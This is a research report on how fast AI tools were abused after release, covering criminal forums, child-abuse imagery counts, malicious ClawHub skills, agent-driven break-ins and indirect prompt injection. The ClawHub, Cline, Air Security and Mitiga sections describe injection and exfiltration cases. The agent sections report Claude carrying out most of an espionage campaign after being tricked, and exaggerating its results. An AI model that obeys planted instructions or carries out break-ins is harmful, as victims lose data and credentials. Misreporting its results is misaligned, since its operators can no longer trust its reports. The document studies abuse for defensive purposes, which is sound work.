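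The researchers did not establish whether the person in each picture had agreed to it, or even existed, and some users asked for bikini pictures of themselves, so none of these figures is a count of victims. The lag would hardly change even if only one in every hundred of the Times's 1.8 million images was abusive. Grok would still have posted 18,000 abusive images in nine days, or about 2,000 a day, and passed the threshold of 1,000 on the first day of the surge, 31 December, or soon after.

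### Counts of AI-generated child abuse imagery

The IWF and the US clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), publish yearly counts of "reports" that many news stories quote, but they define the word differently. An IWF report is usually a web address that an analyst has checked, and it may hold one illegal image or hundreds. NCMEC's reports are tips from the public and from technology companies, which US law requires to report such material when they find it. A tip may contain many files, some of which may also appear in other tips.

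| Year | IWF: reports with realistic AI imagery | IWF: realistic AI images and videos | NCMEC: reports linked to generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | No comparable figure | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 193 | 7,063 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 491 | 8,029 | 1.5 million, or about 400,000 without Amazon's training-data reports |

The IWF's reports rose by 154% in 2025, but the number of images and videos in them rose by only 14%. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives 7,063 realistic images and videos for 2024, only 13 of them videos. In 2025 there were 4,586 still images and 3,443 videos, so still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to over 40% of the total. But Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

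These figures are minimums. IWF analysts label an image as AI-generated only if its source or the data attached to the file suggests it, and they may mistake the most realistic AI images for photographs. The yearly figures also leave out the 2023 forum study, which found far more criminal images in one month than 42 reports would suggest. Still, AI-generated images made up only 1% of the abuse images that the IWF acted on in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

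NCMEC's total for 2025, 1.5 million reports, is the easiest to misread. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in its AI training data. Those images came from elsewhere, so they are not evidence that anyone used AI to make them. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* excludes Amazon's reports and gives a total of more than 400,000. About half of those contain too little information to show what part AI played.

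The best figure for actual abuse in 2025 is therefore about 182,000 reports of people who possessed AI-generated abuse imagery, made it or tried to make it. But in about 145,000 of these reports, someone had put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without typing any instructions, and only about 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed finished AI images. Part of the growth since 2023 must also come from better reporting, because NCMEC only added a box for AI-generated files to its form in October 2023. Companies still seldom use the box. They marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

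Children's own requests for help give a more direct view of the victims. Since 2025, British children who ask the Report Remove helpline to take down a sexual image of themselves have been able to say that they think it is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports in 2025 that included at least one image the child thought was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and the increase may partly reflect growing awareness of the new option. But each report came from a child who had found or feared such an image online, which a count of files or a company's scan of its training data can't show.

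## How quickly did criminals take up chatbots?

Criminals were discussing ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within four months one of them was advertising a chatbot for crime. Regular use took longer. Spammers and romance scammers started early, but AI-assisted programming did not become common on criminal forums until 2026.

| Date | Event | Time since ChatGPT's release |
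|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A forum user advertises a chatbot for illegal purposes | At most 4 months |
| May 2024 | First mention of AI in a bank-fraud community on the forum Dread | 18 months |
| February 2025 | First mention of AI in Dread's money-laundering community | 27 months |
| From January 2026 | Many forum members use AI coding assistants | About 3 years |

Forum posts show what criminals discussed, sold and tried, but seldom whether anyone lost money as a result. These lags therefore don't measure how long it took for abuse to be first recorded or to become large-scale.

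### Talk on Dread

Dread is a discussion forum on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. *All the Pieces Matter* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of Dread's communities, written between February 2018 and January 2026. The researchers arranged the communities by the stages of a fraud, from hacking tools and stolen card data to attacks on banks and money laundering. They then searched the text for 32 AI-related expressions, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and the names of several criminal chatbots.

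Only 1,102 of the 373,024 posts and comments (0.3%) matched. Sundriyal and colleagues report 1.4 matches a month before ChatGPT's release and 29.1 afterwards, a twentyfold increase. They calculated the later rate over 35 months, but their data appear to cover 38, in which case the rate would be 26.8 a month, a nineteenfold increase. The security company Group-IB reports that dark-web posts with AI keywords have risen 371% since 2019, which is less than fivefold. Such growth rates depend heavily on the forums, keywords and starting year chosen.

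The hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches. The bank-fraud community had only three matches and didn't mention AI until May 2024. The laundering community had five, the earliest in February 2025. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that these delays of 18 and 27 months give a preliminary estimate of how much warning investigators would get by watching the hacking community.

Three bank-fraud matches and five laundering matches are too few to support a precise estimate. If three mentions fell at random over 38 months, the first would come after month 18 about one time in seven, so the bank-fraud delay could easily be due to chance. Five random mentions would all come after month 27 only about one time in 500. But if all five laundering mentions came from a single conversation, they would count as one event, and the chance would rise to almost one in three.

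People in the bank fraud and laundering communities talked about AI less, and the small size of these communities doesn't fully explain their low totals. If AI had come up as often there as it did across all the communities other than hacking, there would have been about 9 matches on bank fraud and 15 on laundering.

That doesn't mean they used it less. A launderer who has ChatGPT translate a message has no reason to mention it, and the search terms did not include "AI" on its own. The matches can also overstate use, because a post asking whether ChatGPT is any good counts even if its author never tries it. The 18 and 27 months therefore measure the time until public discussion, and actual use could have begun earlier or later.

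### What forum members used chatbots for

To find out what criminals did with chatbots, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, read posts from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. A keyword search produced 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

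The researchers read and classified 3,203 of these threads. They chose 300 at random and 300 to cover the range of topics, and used a language model to select the remaining 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant, and it was nearly always wrong when used to sort threads into finer categories, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle. The model's selections alone would also have made coding look like the main use of AI, because they left out more common uses that appeared in the random sample. One researcher then read more than 20,000 additional discussions.

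Forum members mainly used chatbots for schemes that already relied on mass-produced text. They generated blogs to earn advertising money, wrote e-books to sell, and ran social media bots. One member explained how to copy a directory of local doctors and have a language model turn the entries into hundreds of web pages. Much of this is spam that does little harm, so only part of it counts as abuse.

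Criminals more clearly took up AI for romance scams and fake sexual chats. Scammers had long used ready-made packs of pictures and videos, and AI let them improvise. In early 2025 one forum member described replying to people with a cloned voice and occasionally making video calls with a deepfaked face. But other members doubted that many people made a living this way. Some complained that AI had hurt their business, because lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead and had become warier of automated messages.

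Hughes and colleagues found much less change in technical crime. They saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and almost no discussion of using AI to run networks of hijacked computers or for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Skilled programmers used chatbots much as they had used search engines, to look up errors and write routine code. Novices gained little because they could already download or buy working attack scripts, and they couldn't repair a chatbot's code when it failed.

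Safeguards also slowed people down. Early on, forum members shared jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. After late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working, but found them slower and less capable.

Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. From January onwards, forum members started using Claude for programming in large numbers, and skills for AI agents were in heavy demand. Members mostly used Claude to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still struggled, and many people announced a finished program and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

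The three-year lag for programming depends partly on which release it is measured from. Legitimate software companies adopted the updated Claude models on a large scale at about the same time. If those models were the first to make AI programming worthwhile for most people, the lag measured from their release was probably months at most.

Open forums reveal little about professional criminals, who work in closed groups. Hughes and colleagues answer that if chatbots had transformed cybercrime, somebody would be selling the tools or publishing guides, as has happened with earlier techniques. This is a good argument about tools that beginners would pay for, but a weaker one about a gang that profits from keeping its method secret. They accept that deepfake fraud against companies seems to be the work of professionals whom their data barely cover.

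Their study also shows why a fall in the number of posts about a technology could accompany either growing or shrinking use. Threads about automatically written articles peaked early and then declined, which they interpret as a sign of success, since people stopped asking once the methods worked. Threads about criminal chatbots also declined, but they interpret that decline as a sign of failure. Only the content of the posts distinguishes the two cases.

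### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

An advertisement from early 2023 offered an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with anything illegal and keep its users anonymous. WormGPT, FraudGPT and other products followed, and the press and security companies gave them a lot of attention. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found mostly requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. They found no significant evidence that any beginner had used one of these products to learn to hack or to build a working tool.

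The people behind one much-publicised product wrote in a farewell message that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions, that it ran on the freely available model GPT-J 6B, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

Independent tests support their account. In 2023 Zilong Lin and colleagues examined 212 such services and found that they relied on just eight underlying systems. According to *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, the researchers asked for programs that would exploit two flaws in the call-centre software VICIdial. None of the 22 programs that ran worked. Seven of 39 programs succeeded against a practice website full of deliberate flaws, though not through the flaws the researchers had specified. These results explain why early products disappointed, but they are no guide to current ones because models have improved enormously since then.

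By 2024 criminals seemed to have given up training their own language models and were jailbreaking existing ones instead, according to TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024). ThreatDown (2026) found that the operators of several of the most active malicious tools rented mainstream models and sold access through ordinary websites with pricing pages. In July 2026 it also counted more than 6,000 models that publishers on the sharing site Hugging Face described as free of safeguards. Such models are therefore easy to obtain, but many of the people who download them have no criminal purpose.

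Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that criminal buyers worried that sellers were recording their conversations or had built in hidden ways to steal their data. They had similar fears about mainstream chatbots and advised one another to leave identifying details out of their prompts.

The first criminal chatbot appeared quickly, but its launch date is poor evidence of when abuse began. An advertisement shows only that someone hoped to sell a product, not that the product worked or that a buyer harmed anyone with it.

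### Did reports of abuse rise after ChatGPT's release?

Another approach is to skip the criminals and count the harm. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that compared abuse reports from before and after ChatGPT's release and found an increase. The study draws on two public databases:

- AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses that people or security programs have caught attacking computers or sending spam. The researchers gathered 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023.
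- Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. The researchers gathered 281,115 from January 2021 to October 2023.

They used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it, and tests whether the line jumps or changes slope. The equation is:

**Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃P + error**

Y is the number of reports in a week, and T is the number of weeks since the data began. D is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. P is the number of weeks since the release and is 0 before it.

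| Coefficient | Meaning | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Weekly reports at the start | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| β₁ | Change per week before the release | +14,110 (not significant) | +4.2 |
| β₂ | Jump at the release | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| β₃ | Change in the slope after the release | −16,670 (not significant) | +10.2 |

Extending the earlier trend lines to the end of November 2022 gives about 4.6 million address reports and 950 scam reports a week. The jumps are large, at roughly 24% and 76% of those levels.

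β₃ is easy to misread. The value of −16,670 does not mean that address reports fell by that number every week after the release. It has to be added to the earlier rise of 14,110, which leaves a fall of about 2,600 a week, or almost no trend. The same sum for scams gives a rise of about 14 a week, more than three times as fast as before.

Reports in one week tend to resemble those of the week before, and ignoring this makes a regression's results look more certain than they are. The researchers ran a second model that accounts for this and, for scam reports, also for the price of Bitcoin. The jump in address reports stayed at 1.12 million, with a 95% confidence interval from 518,000 to 1.72 million. The jump in scam reports was about 700, but its interval ran from 58 to 1,342, and the faster growth afterwards was no longer statistically significant.

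The regression on the scam figures also seems to have left out a large share of the 281,115 reports. The fitted values in a regression of this kind must add up to the number of reports that went into it, and here they add up to only about 164,000.

Even if both jumps are real, ChatGPT may not have caused them. The method attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, and several other changes could have contributed. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Its collapse gave scammers many anxious people to target and may have made other victims more willing to report. The Bitcoin price captures only part of these effects.

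The address data begin in January 2022, only eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so they include no earlier December. If attacks always increase around Christmas, the regression's estimate of ChatGPT's effect would also include part of that seasonal increase.

Reporting habits may also have changed. Companies can set their security software to report to AbuseIPDB automatically, and if a few large companies started doing so, they could add many thousands of reports even if attacks did not increase. A scam database also receives more reports as more people hear of it.

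The speed of the supposed effect is another reason to doubt it. For ChatGPT to explain the whole jump in address reports, criminals would have had to increase attacks by about a quarter almost at once, while forum members were still finding out what the chatbot could do. The researchers could further test the result by moving the release date a few months in either direction to see whether the false dates produce jumps of similar size. They could also look at a kind of abuse that a chatbot can't assist, which should show no jump if ChatGPT caused the increase. They warn that unmeasured factors could have affected the results.

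### Why talk, use and harm have different lags

The three studies' findings are compatible. They seem to disagree because the studies measured different things. On Dread, AI took years to reach some kinds of fraud. Hughes and colleagues saw early use but little disruption, and the abuse databases show a sudden rise.

Suppose a romance scammer starts using ChatGPT in March 2023 to write to people in better English, and never mentions it on Dread or anywhere else in public. A victim sends him cryptocurrency in August and reports the theft in October. The report doesn't mention AI, because the victim doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the messages. The lag to use is three months, the lag to harm is eight, and the lag to a report is ten.

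Criminals can also discuss a new tool long before they use it. Posting about it takes little effort, while adopting it means changing a method that already earns money. This is consistent with the hacking community on Dread, where AI soon became a common topic, and with the criminal chatbots, which many people discussed but few found useful.

The forum evidence also makes the jump in Chainabuse's reports more believable than the other jump. Forum members used chatbots mainly to write to people, so if ChatGPT increased any kind of abuse in 2023, it more likely increased scams than attacks on computers. An increase in scams would be consistent with some of the growth in Chainabuse's reports over the following year, but hardly with a 76% jump immediately on ChatGPT's release.

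### What AI companies report

Unlike forums and victims, AI companies can see what people type into their chatbots. OpenAI has disrupted more than forty networks of abusers since 2024, according to Thales' *Weekly Summary Cyberattacks October 02-08* (2025). That count starts more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show when abuse began.

The cases OpenAI describes resemble what Hughes and colleagues saw on the forums. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that scammers had ChatGPT write messages that were more engaging and sounded more like a native speaker's. In a phishing case OpenAI described, the attackers asked for polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, and for code to speed up routine tasks. They took care over tone and regional vocabulary but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

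OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers "novel offensive capabilities" (quoted in Anvilogic, 2025). The security company Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) similarly describes criminals using AI mainly to speed up routine work such as translating messages and correcting code.

The dates in these reports often show when somebody noticed the abuse rather than when it began. In May 2024 an outside source told OpenAI that a suspected Chinese hacking group, SweetSpecter, was sending phishing emails to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI then identified ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to the group (OpenAI, 2024). The tip came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but the group may have been using the chatbot for some time before that.

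OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, places a meaningful share of the activity in a "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or harmful depending on the context. For example, a request to translate a friendly message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a lonely traveller. Any count of abuse therefore depends on how suspicious OpenAI's investigators are.

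The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have interests at stake. A report of banned accounts and refused requests makes the safeguards look effective, but it can't include abusers the company missed or those who ran an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI's finding that its models gave attackers nothing new helps its reputation, but the finding is more credible because the forum researchers independently found something similar.

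Security companies have the opposite incentive, as the sellers of spam filters did. Hughes and colleagues warn that these companies gain from presenting small experiments as a major trend. The researchers' own conclusion is also limited, because the forums would reveal little about a skilled criminal working alone. In August 2025 Anthropic described a case of that kind, in which criminals used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations within a month, according to ASIS International. That is well above the threshold for large-scale abuse, and Claude carried out part of the operation as an agent.

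## How quickly have AI agents been abused?

The first known malicious skills appeared on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, about three weeks after the marketplace opened. Nine days later, more than 1,000 had appeared. Attackers took a few months to start using agents for large-scale break-ins. It is much less certain how soon they began planting instructions in material that agents read, because researchers have published many demonstrations but few cases have known victims.

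| Abuse | Release | Lag to first recorded abuse | Lag to large-scale abuse | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | 4 to 6 January 2026 | About 3 weeks (27 January) | At most 32 days (5 February) | Good |
| Break-ins with the agent Claude Code | 24 February 2025 as a preview; 22 May 2025 in full | At most 6 months from the preview, or 14 weeks from the full release | The same | Fair; the dates of the abuse come from Anthropic alone |
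| Planted instructions | Differs from agent to agent | No firm date | About 2 months in one case (February 2026) | Poor |

### When did ClawHub open?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Many owners connect it to their email, files and accounts. Its code history begins on 24 November 2025. Willison (2026) found that the project had gone through six names or spellings by May 2026, including Clawdbot and Moltbot. Its marketplace was originally called ClawdHub. These name changes make it easy to miss early records or confuse one part of the project with another.

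Accounts differ on whether malicious skills first appeared in late December or late January. The project's own records rule out December, at least for ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists support for skills under a test version dated 21 December 2025, but as of the afternoon of 6 January it did not mention a public marketplace. OpenClaw's *ClawdHub* (2026), a guide inviting anyone to browse, install and publish skills, dates from late that evening.

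Two second-hand sources suggest that the site was working slightly earlier. EarlyTerms' *ClawHub* (2026) dates the marketplace's code repository to 3 January, and LLMBase's *Clawdhub OpenClaw Skill* (2026), which copies ClawHub's listings, shows a skill created on 4 January. ClawHub therefore opened between 4 and 6 January, a two-day range that hardly affects the lag.

The December date may come from a demonstration that had no victims. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed that month that a skill posing as an image converter could run ransomware.

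### The first wave on ClawHub

*ClawHavoc*, the Chinese security company Antiy's report on the attack, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. The skill posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* gives "at least 14" for the same three days, citing an earlier OpenSourceMalware count. Attackers added another 386 between 31 January and 2 February, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu.

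The lag to first recorded abuse is thus 21 to 23 days. It could be slightly shorter, because the first skill on the list was already at version 1.0.1, and OpenSourceMalware could not date one skill that had disappeared from the site.

By 5 February, Antiy had found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, so abuse had become large-scale within 32 days of the opening. Download figures support this date. By about 3 February, hightower6eu's skills alone had almost 7,000 downloads, according to OpenSourceMalware. Attackers can inflate such figures, but the malicious skills would still have reached 1,000 people if only one download in seven was genuine.

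The three-week figure measures how long abuse took once strangers could easily distribute skills to one another. The lag is longer when measured from earlier events. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, about three months before the first malicious one appeared on ClawHub, and OpenClaw supported them 37 days before that skill appeared.

The attackers tricked users rather than exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw. Each skill came with hundreds of lines of professional-looking documentation, which told the user to install a helper program first. The helper was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. Koi (2026), a report by the security company that named the campaign ClawHavoc, identified the Mac version as Atomic Stealer, which criminals could already rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. To publish a skill on ClawHub, attackers needed only an account on the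 code-sharing site GitHub that was at least a week old.

Most of the malicious skills used this familiar approach. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) classified 703 of them from ClawHub and found that 86.6% were built to deliver ordinary malware. About a third targeted cryptocurrency owners. Only 12 skills, or 1.7%, attacked the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals. The criminals could reach victims in a new way without inventing a new crime, which helps explain how they could act within weeks, although npm's equally open registry went years without a recorded attack.

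### Why do the counts of malicious skills differ?

Researchers have published very different totals for the same marketplace. *ClawdPwned* audited skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a standard list of security risks in software built on language models. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned skills for the security company Snyk, then checked suspicious ones by hand.

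| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Skills that were "likely malicious" |
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Every skill then on ClawHub |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Only cases confirmed by hand |
| Antiy, 5 February | ClawHub's whole history | 1,184 | None | Packages from 12 accounts, including deleted ones |
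| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% | A continued scan of the growing site |

Timing explains part of the difference. ClawHub was growing by hundreds of skills a day, and the main attacker uploaded most of his skills from 31 January onwards. *ClawdPwned* covered about 300 fewer skills than Koi's first audit, so its data probably predates most of those uploads.

The Snyk figure of 76 is a minimum. Automatic checks found critical problems in 534 of the 3,984 skills, but the researchers did not have time to review all of those by hand. Careless developers can also trigger the checks, so the 534 may include skills that are not malicious. Koi's count of 341 lies between the two figures.

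Antiy's total of 1,184 malicious skills is cumulative, and ClawHub had already removed most of them when Antiy counted 3,498 skills remaining on the site. The two figures therefore don't show that a third of ClawHub was malicious. Antiy may also have counted new versions of a skill separately, which would raise its total further, whereas the Snyk researchers counted each skill once.

The audits also differ on what makes a skill malicious. *ClawdPwned* includes a skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. It also includes reddit-trends, which it describes as a tool for manipulating votes with multiple accounts. OpenSourceMalware lists reddit-trends too, but for installing malware.

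A few attackers greatly affected all these figures. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to one campaign. Without that campaign, it would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2% instead of 12%. The count of 335 may be slightly too low. Koi assigned three more skills, including the first one from 27 January, to a separate campaign because they used a different fake program, but OpenSourceMalware found that they contacted the same server. Similarly, two accounts were responsible for 1,067 of the 1,184 packages in Antiy's total.

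The share of malicious skills in a marketplace is therefore a poor measure of how many people are attacking it, because one person with a script can multiply that share by fifty in a weekend by uploading copies. Such copying affects the date of the first attack much less.

Later counts depend heavily on the scanning software. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results of three scanners for 61,990 skills listed in June 2026. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three agreed on only 446. Two people then reviewed a sample by hand. The best scanner had caught 61% of the skills they thought deserved a closer look, and the worst 22%. Most of the flags were "suspicious" rather than "malicious", so even an accurate scanner's total would include many skills whose authors meant no harm.

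### What happened after ClawHub added safeguards?

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first added a button for reporting skills, and the site automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. On 5 February, 8 of Snyk's 76 confirmed cases were still available. ClawHub then began to screen skills with its own scanner and with VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs.

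Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them appeared on 17 May and used almost the same fake installation instructions as the January wave. A third delivered the same kind of password-stealing malware.

The other two were schemes designed for agents. One skill offered advice on banks and brokers, but told the agent to recommend links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change those links after installation. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to buy a new token after the operator had bought it at the lowest price. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' purchases for real demand. Both schemes appeared within five months of ClawHub opening. Five skills are too few to show whether the safeguards reduced abuse overall,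 especially since Unit 42 was looking for skills that got past them.

Attackers also moved to other marketplaces. In July 2026, a malicious skill on skills.sh, another large catalogue, was installed more than 1.7 million times, according to Li and colleagues. It stole credentials from software developers' computers and from the automated systems that build and test their programs. These systems may install the same skill repeatedly, so the number of victims was probably far lower than the number of installations, but it would have to be 1,700 times lower to fall below the threshold for large-scale abuse.

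The companies hosting that skill removed it within 12 hours of being told. Removal did little to help people who had already installed it, because a marketplace can't delete files from a user's computer. Copies also remained on other sites. For both reasons, the end of a campaign is harder to date than its start.

### Break-ins carried out with agents

The best-documented intrusions involve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write software and run commands on a computer. Anthropic released a preview on 24 February 2025 and the full version on 22 May. On 27 August it disclosed an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, in which the attacker had used Claude Code to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand.

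The lag was therefore at most six months from the preview, or 14 weeks from the full release. The preview is the better starting point if a basic agent was enough for the attack, and the full release is better if the attacker needed the stronger models Anthropic launched the same day. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell which was the case.

Attackers may have abused agents on a small scale before the first recorded case in this series, which was already large-scale. A single break-in with an agent's help would be unlikely to be reported publicly, so the record probably begins with the first campaign big enough for Anthropic to notice and publicise. The lag to the true first case could be much shorter than the recorded one.

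Anthropic detected a second campaign in mid-September 2025, less than seven months after the preview, and disclosed it on 13 November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. The group got Claude to cooperate by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

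The campaign targeted about 30 organisations but succeeded against only a small number, so it may not have reached the threshold of 10 breaches. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

A report in June 2026 described an amateur who had breached 14 companies with an agent, again enough to count as large-scale abuse. The lag from Claude Code's preview is at most 16 months, but that figure would be misleading if the amateur depended on a much newer agent or model.

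The amateur succeeded even though Hughes and colleagues still saw beginners on criminal forums struggling with AI tools that year. Both findings can be true if most beginners fail and a few succeed, but the case makes it harder to argue that only professionals can use agents for serious break-ins.

As with chatbots, most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can't see attackers who use open-weight models. Victims may find an intruder's commands in their records but be unable to tell whether a person or an agent typed them. The lags for Claude Code are therefore upper limits, and they are little help in estimating how soon attackers began to use other products.

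### Stolen access to AI models

Attackers can also use somebody else's account. Programs normally connect to a paid AI service with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. A thief who copies the key can run the model at that customer's expense. The AI company's records will then show the victim as the user, and banning the account won't stop a thief who has other stolen keys.

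One ClawHub skill, rankaj, was made for this kind of theft. It posed as a weather assistant and sent its author a file in which OpenClaw stored its keys, including keys for services such as Claude and OpenAI's models. Koi found rankaj in its first audit, so the skill appeared at most four weeks after ClawHub opened. The malware in the main campaign could also take such keys, along with everything else on the computer.

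The crime is older than OpenClaw. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach AI models, a practice it named "LLMjacking". ClawHub gave thieves a new way to collect keys, and agent owners were good targets because an agent needs a working key to do anything. Nobody has published a count of the keys stolen through ClawHub or of what the thieves did with them.

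### Planted instructions

An agent reads web pages, emails and documents to do its job, and it can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from instructions that someone else put there. An attacker can exploit this without breaking into the owner's computer or persuading the owner to install anything. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

The largest demonstration took place in June 2026. Li and colleagues recount that researchers at Air Security published a harmless-looking skill and advertised it on Instagram to designers and marketers. The skill contained instructions for agents to consult a web page that the researchers controlled. After the skill passed review and people installed it, the researchers put new instructions on the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. None of the scanners the researchers tried had flagged the skill.

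Criminals could have done the same at that scale, but a demonstration isn't abuse. The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on outside sources that someone might change. This measures exposure, and most of those sources may never be used in an attack.

The public record consists mostly of demonstrations. Li and colleagues describe seven security incidents involving skills, but only two were criminal campaigns, the first wave on ClawHub and the July campaign on skills.sh. Both relied mainly on malicious skills that people installed. The other five were demonstrations or flaws that researchers reported.

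The attack on Cline, a programming agent, is a clearer case with real victims. Cline's developers had set up an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. In early February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could hijack this agent by putting instructions in a report's title, and then steal the credentials used to publish Cline. On 17 February an attacker used one of those credentials to publish an altered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. The altered version had about 4,000 downloads before the developers withdrew it.

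That was about two months after the bug-sorting agent went into service. The attacker apparently used the weakness Khan had found, but the planted instructions were only the first step of the attack, and most of the victims were people whose agents had never read those instructions. The attacker installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, so the damage was small compared with what other software could have done. Two months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for this one agent, but not for planted instructions in general.

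Counts of planted instructions vary with the definition. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills, whereas Guo and colleagues call it nearly absent from theirs, although both samples came from ClawHub. The main reason is probably that fake installation instructions can be classified in two ways. A sentence such as "install this program first" can work as a planted instruction to an agent or as an ordinary trick on a person. Guo and colleagues classified most skills with such instructions by the malware they delivered.

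Victims may also have no way of noticing the abuse. In another demonstration, in February 2026, researchers at the security company Mitiga published a skill that copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server and left nothing in the agent's activity log. If a criminal did this, the developer might find out only when the code appeared elsewhere, and would then have little reason to suspect the agent. The small number of recorded victims is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

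## What does the record of attacks on software flaws show?

Attackers use only a small share of publicly known software flaws, but they often start within days of publication, and sometimes before it. The evidence is much better than for AI agents. Known flaws get a number and a publication date in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and security companies' sensors around the world log attempts to exploit these flaws. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) combined the two sources in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* and found attempted attacks on 12,243 (6.4%) of the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022.

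Time to exploit is the number of days from a flaw's public disclosure, or from the release of its patch (the software update that repairs it), to the flaw's first known use in an attack. The number is negative when the attack comes first. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists, and an n-day if they first use it afterwards.

### What Google's series measures

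The most quoted figures come from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Mandiant's mean time to exploit was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024, and that Mandiant estimates minus 7 days for 2025. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* adds figures of 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023, and applies the 63-day figure to 2018 and 2019 together.

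Each figure is the average number of days from a flaw's patch to the first known attack on it. The averages cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so they can't show how likely attackers are to use a new one.

The time to exploitation also depends on whether it is measured from disclosure or from the patch. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 flaws, found that the patch came about 9 days after disclosure on average. If that gap was the same in 2025, Google's figure of minus 7 days from the patch would be plus 2 days from disclosure.

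A mean can also misrepresent the typical case. Suppose attackers use nine flaws 5 days after disclosure and a tenth flaw 100 days before. The mean lag is (9 × 5 − 100) ÷ 10, or minus 5.5 days, although nine of the ten attacks came after disclosure. The median, the middle value when the lags are in order, is 5 days.

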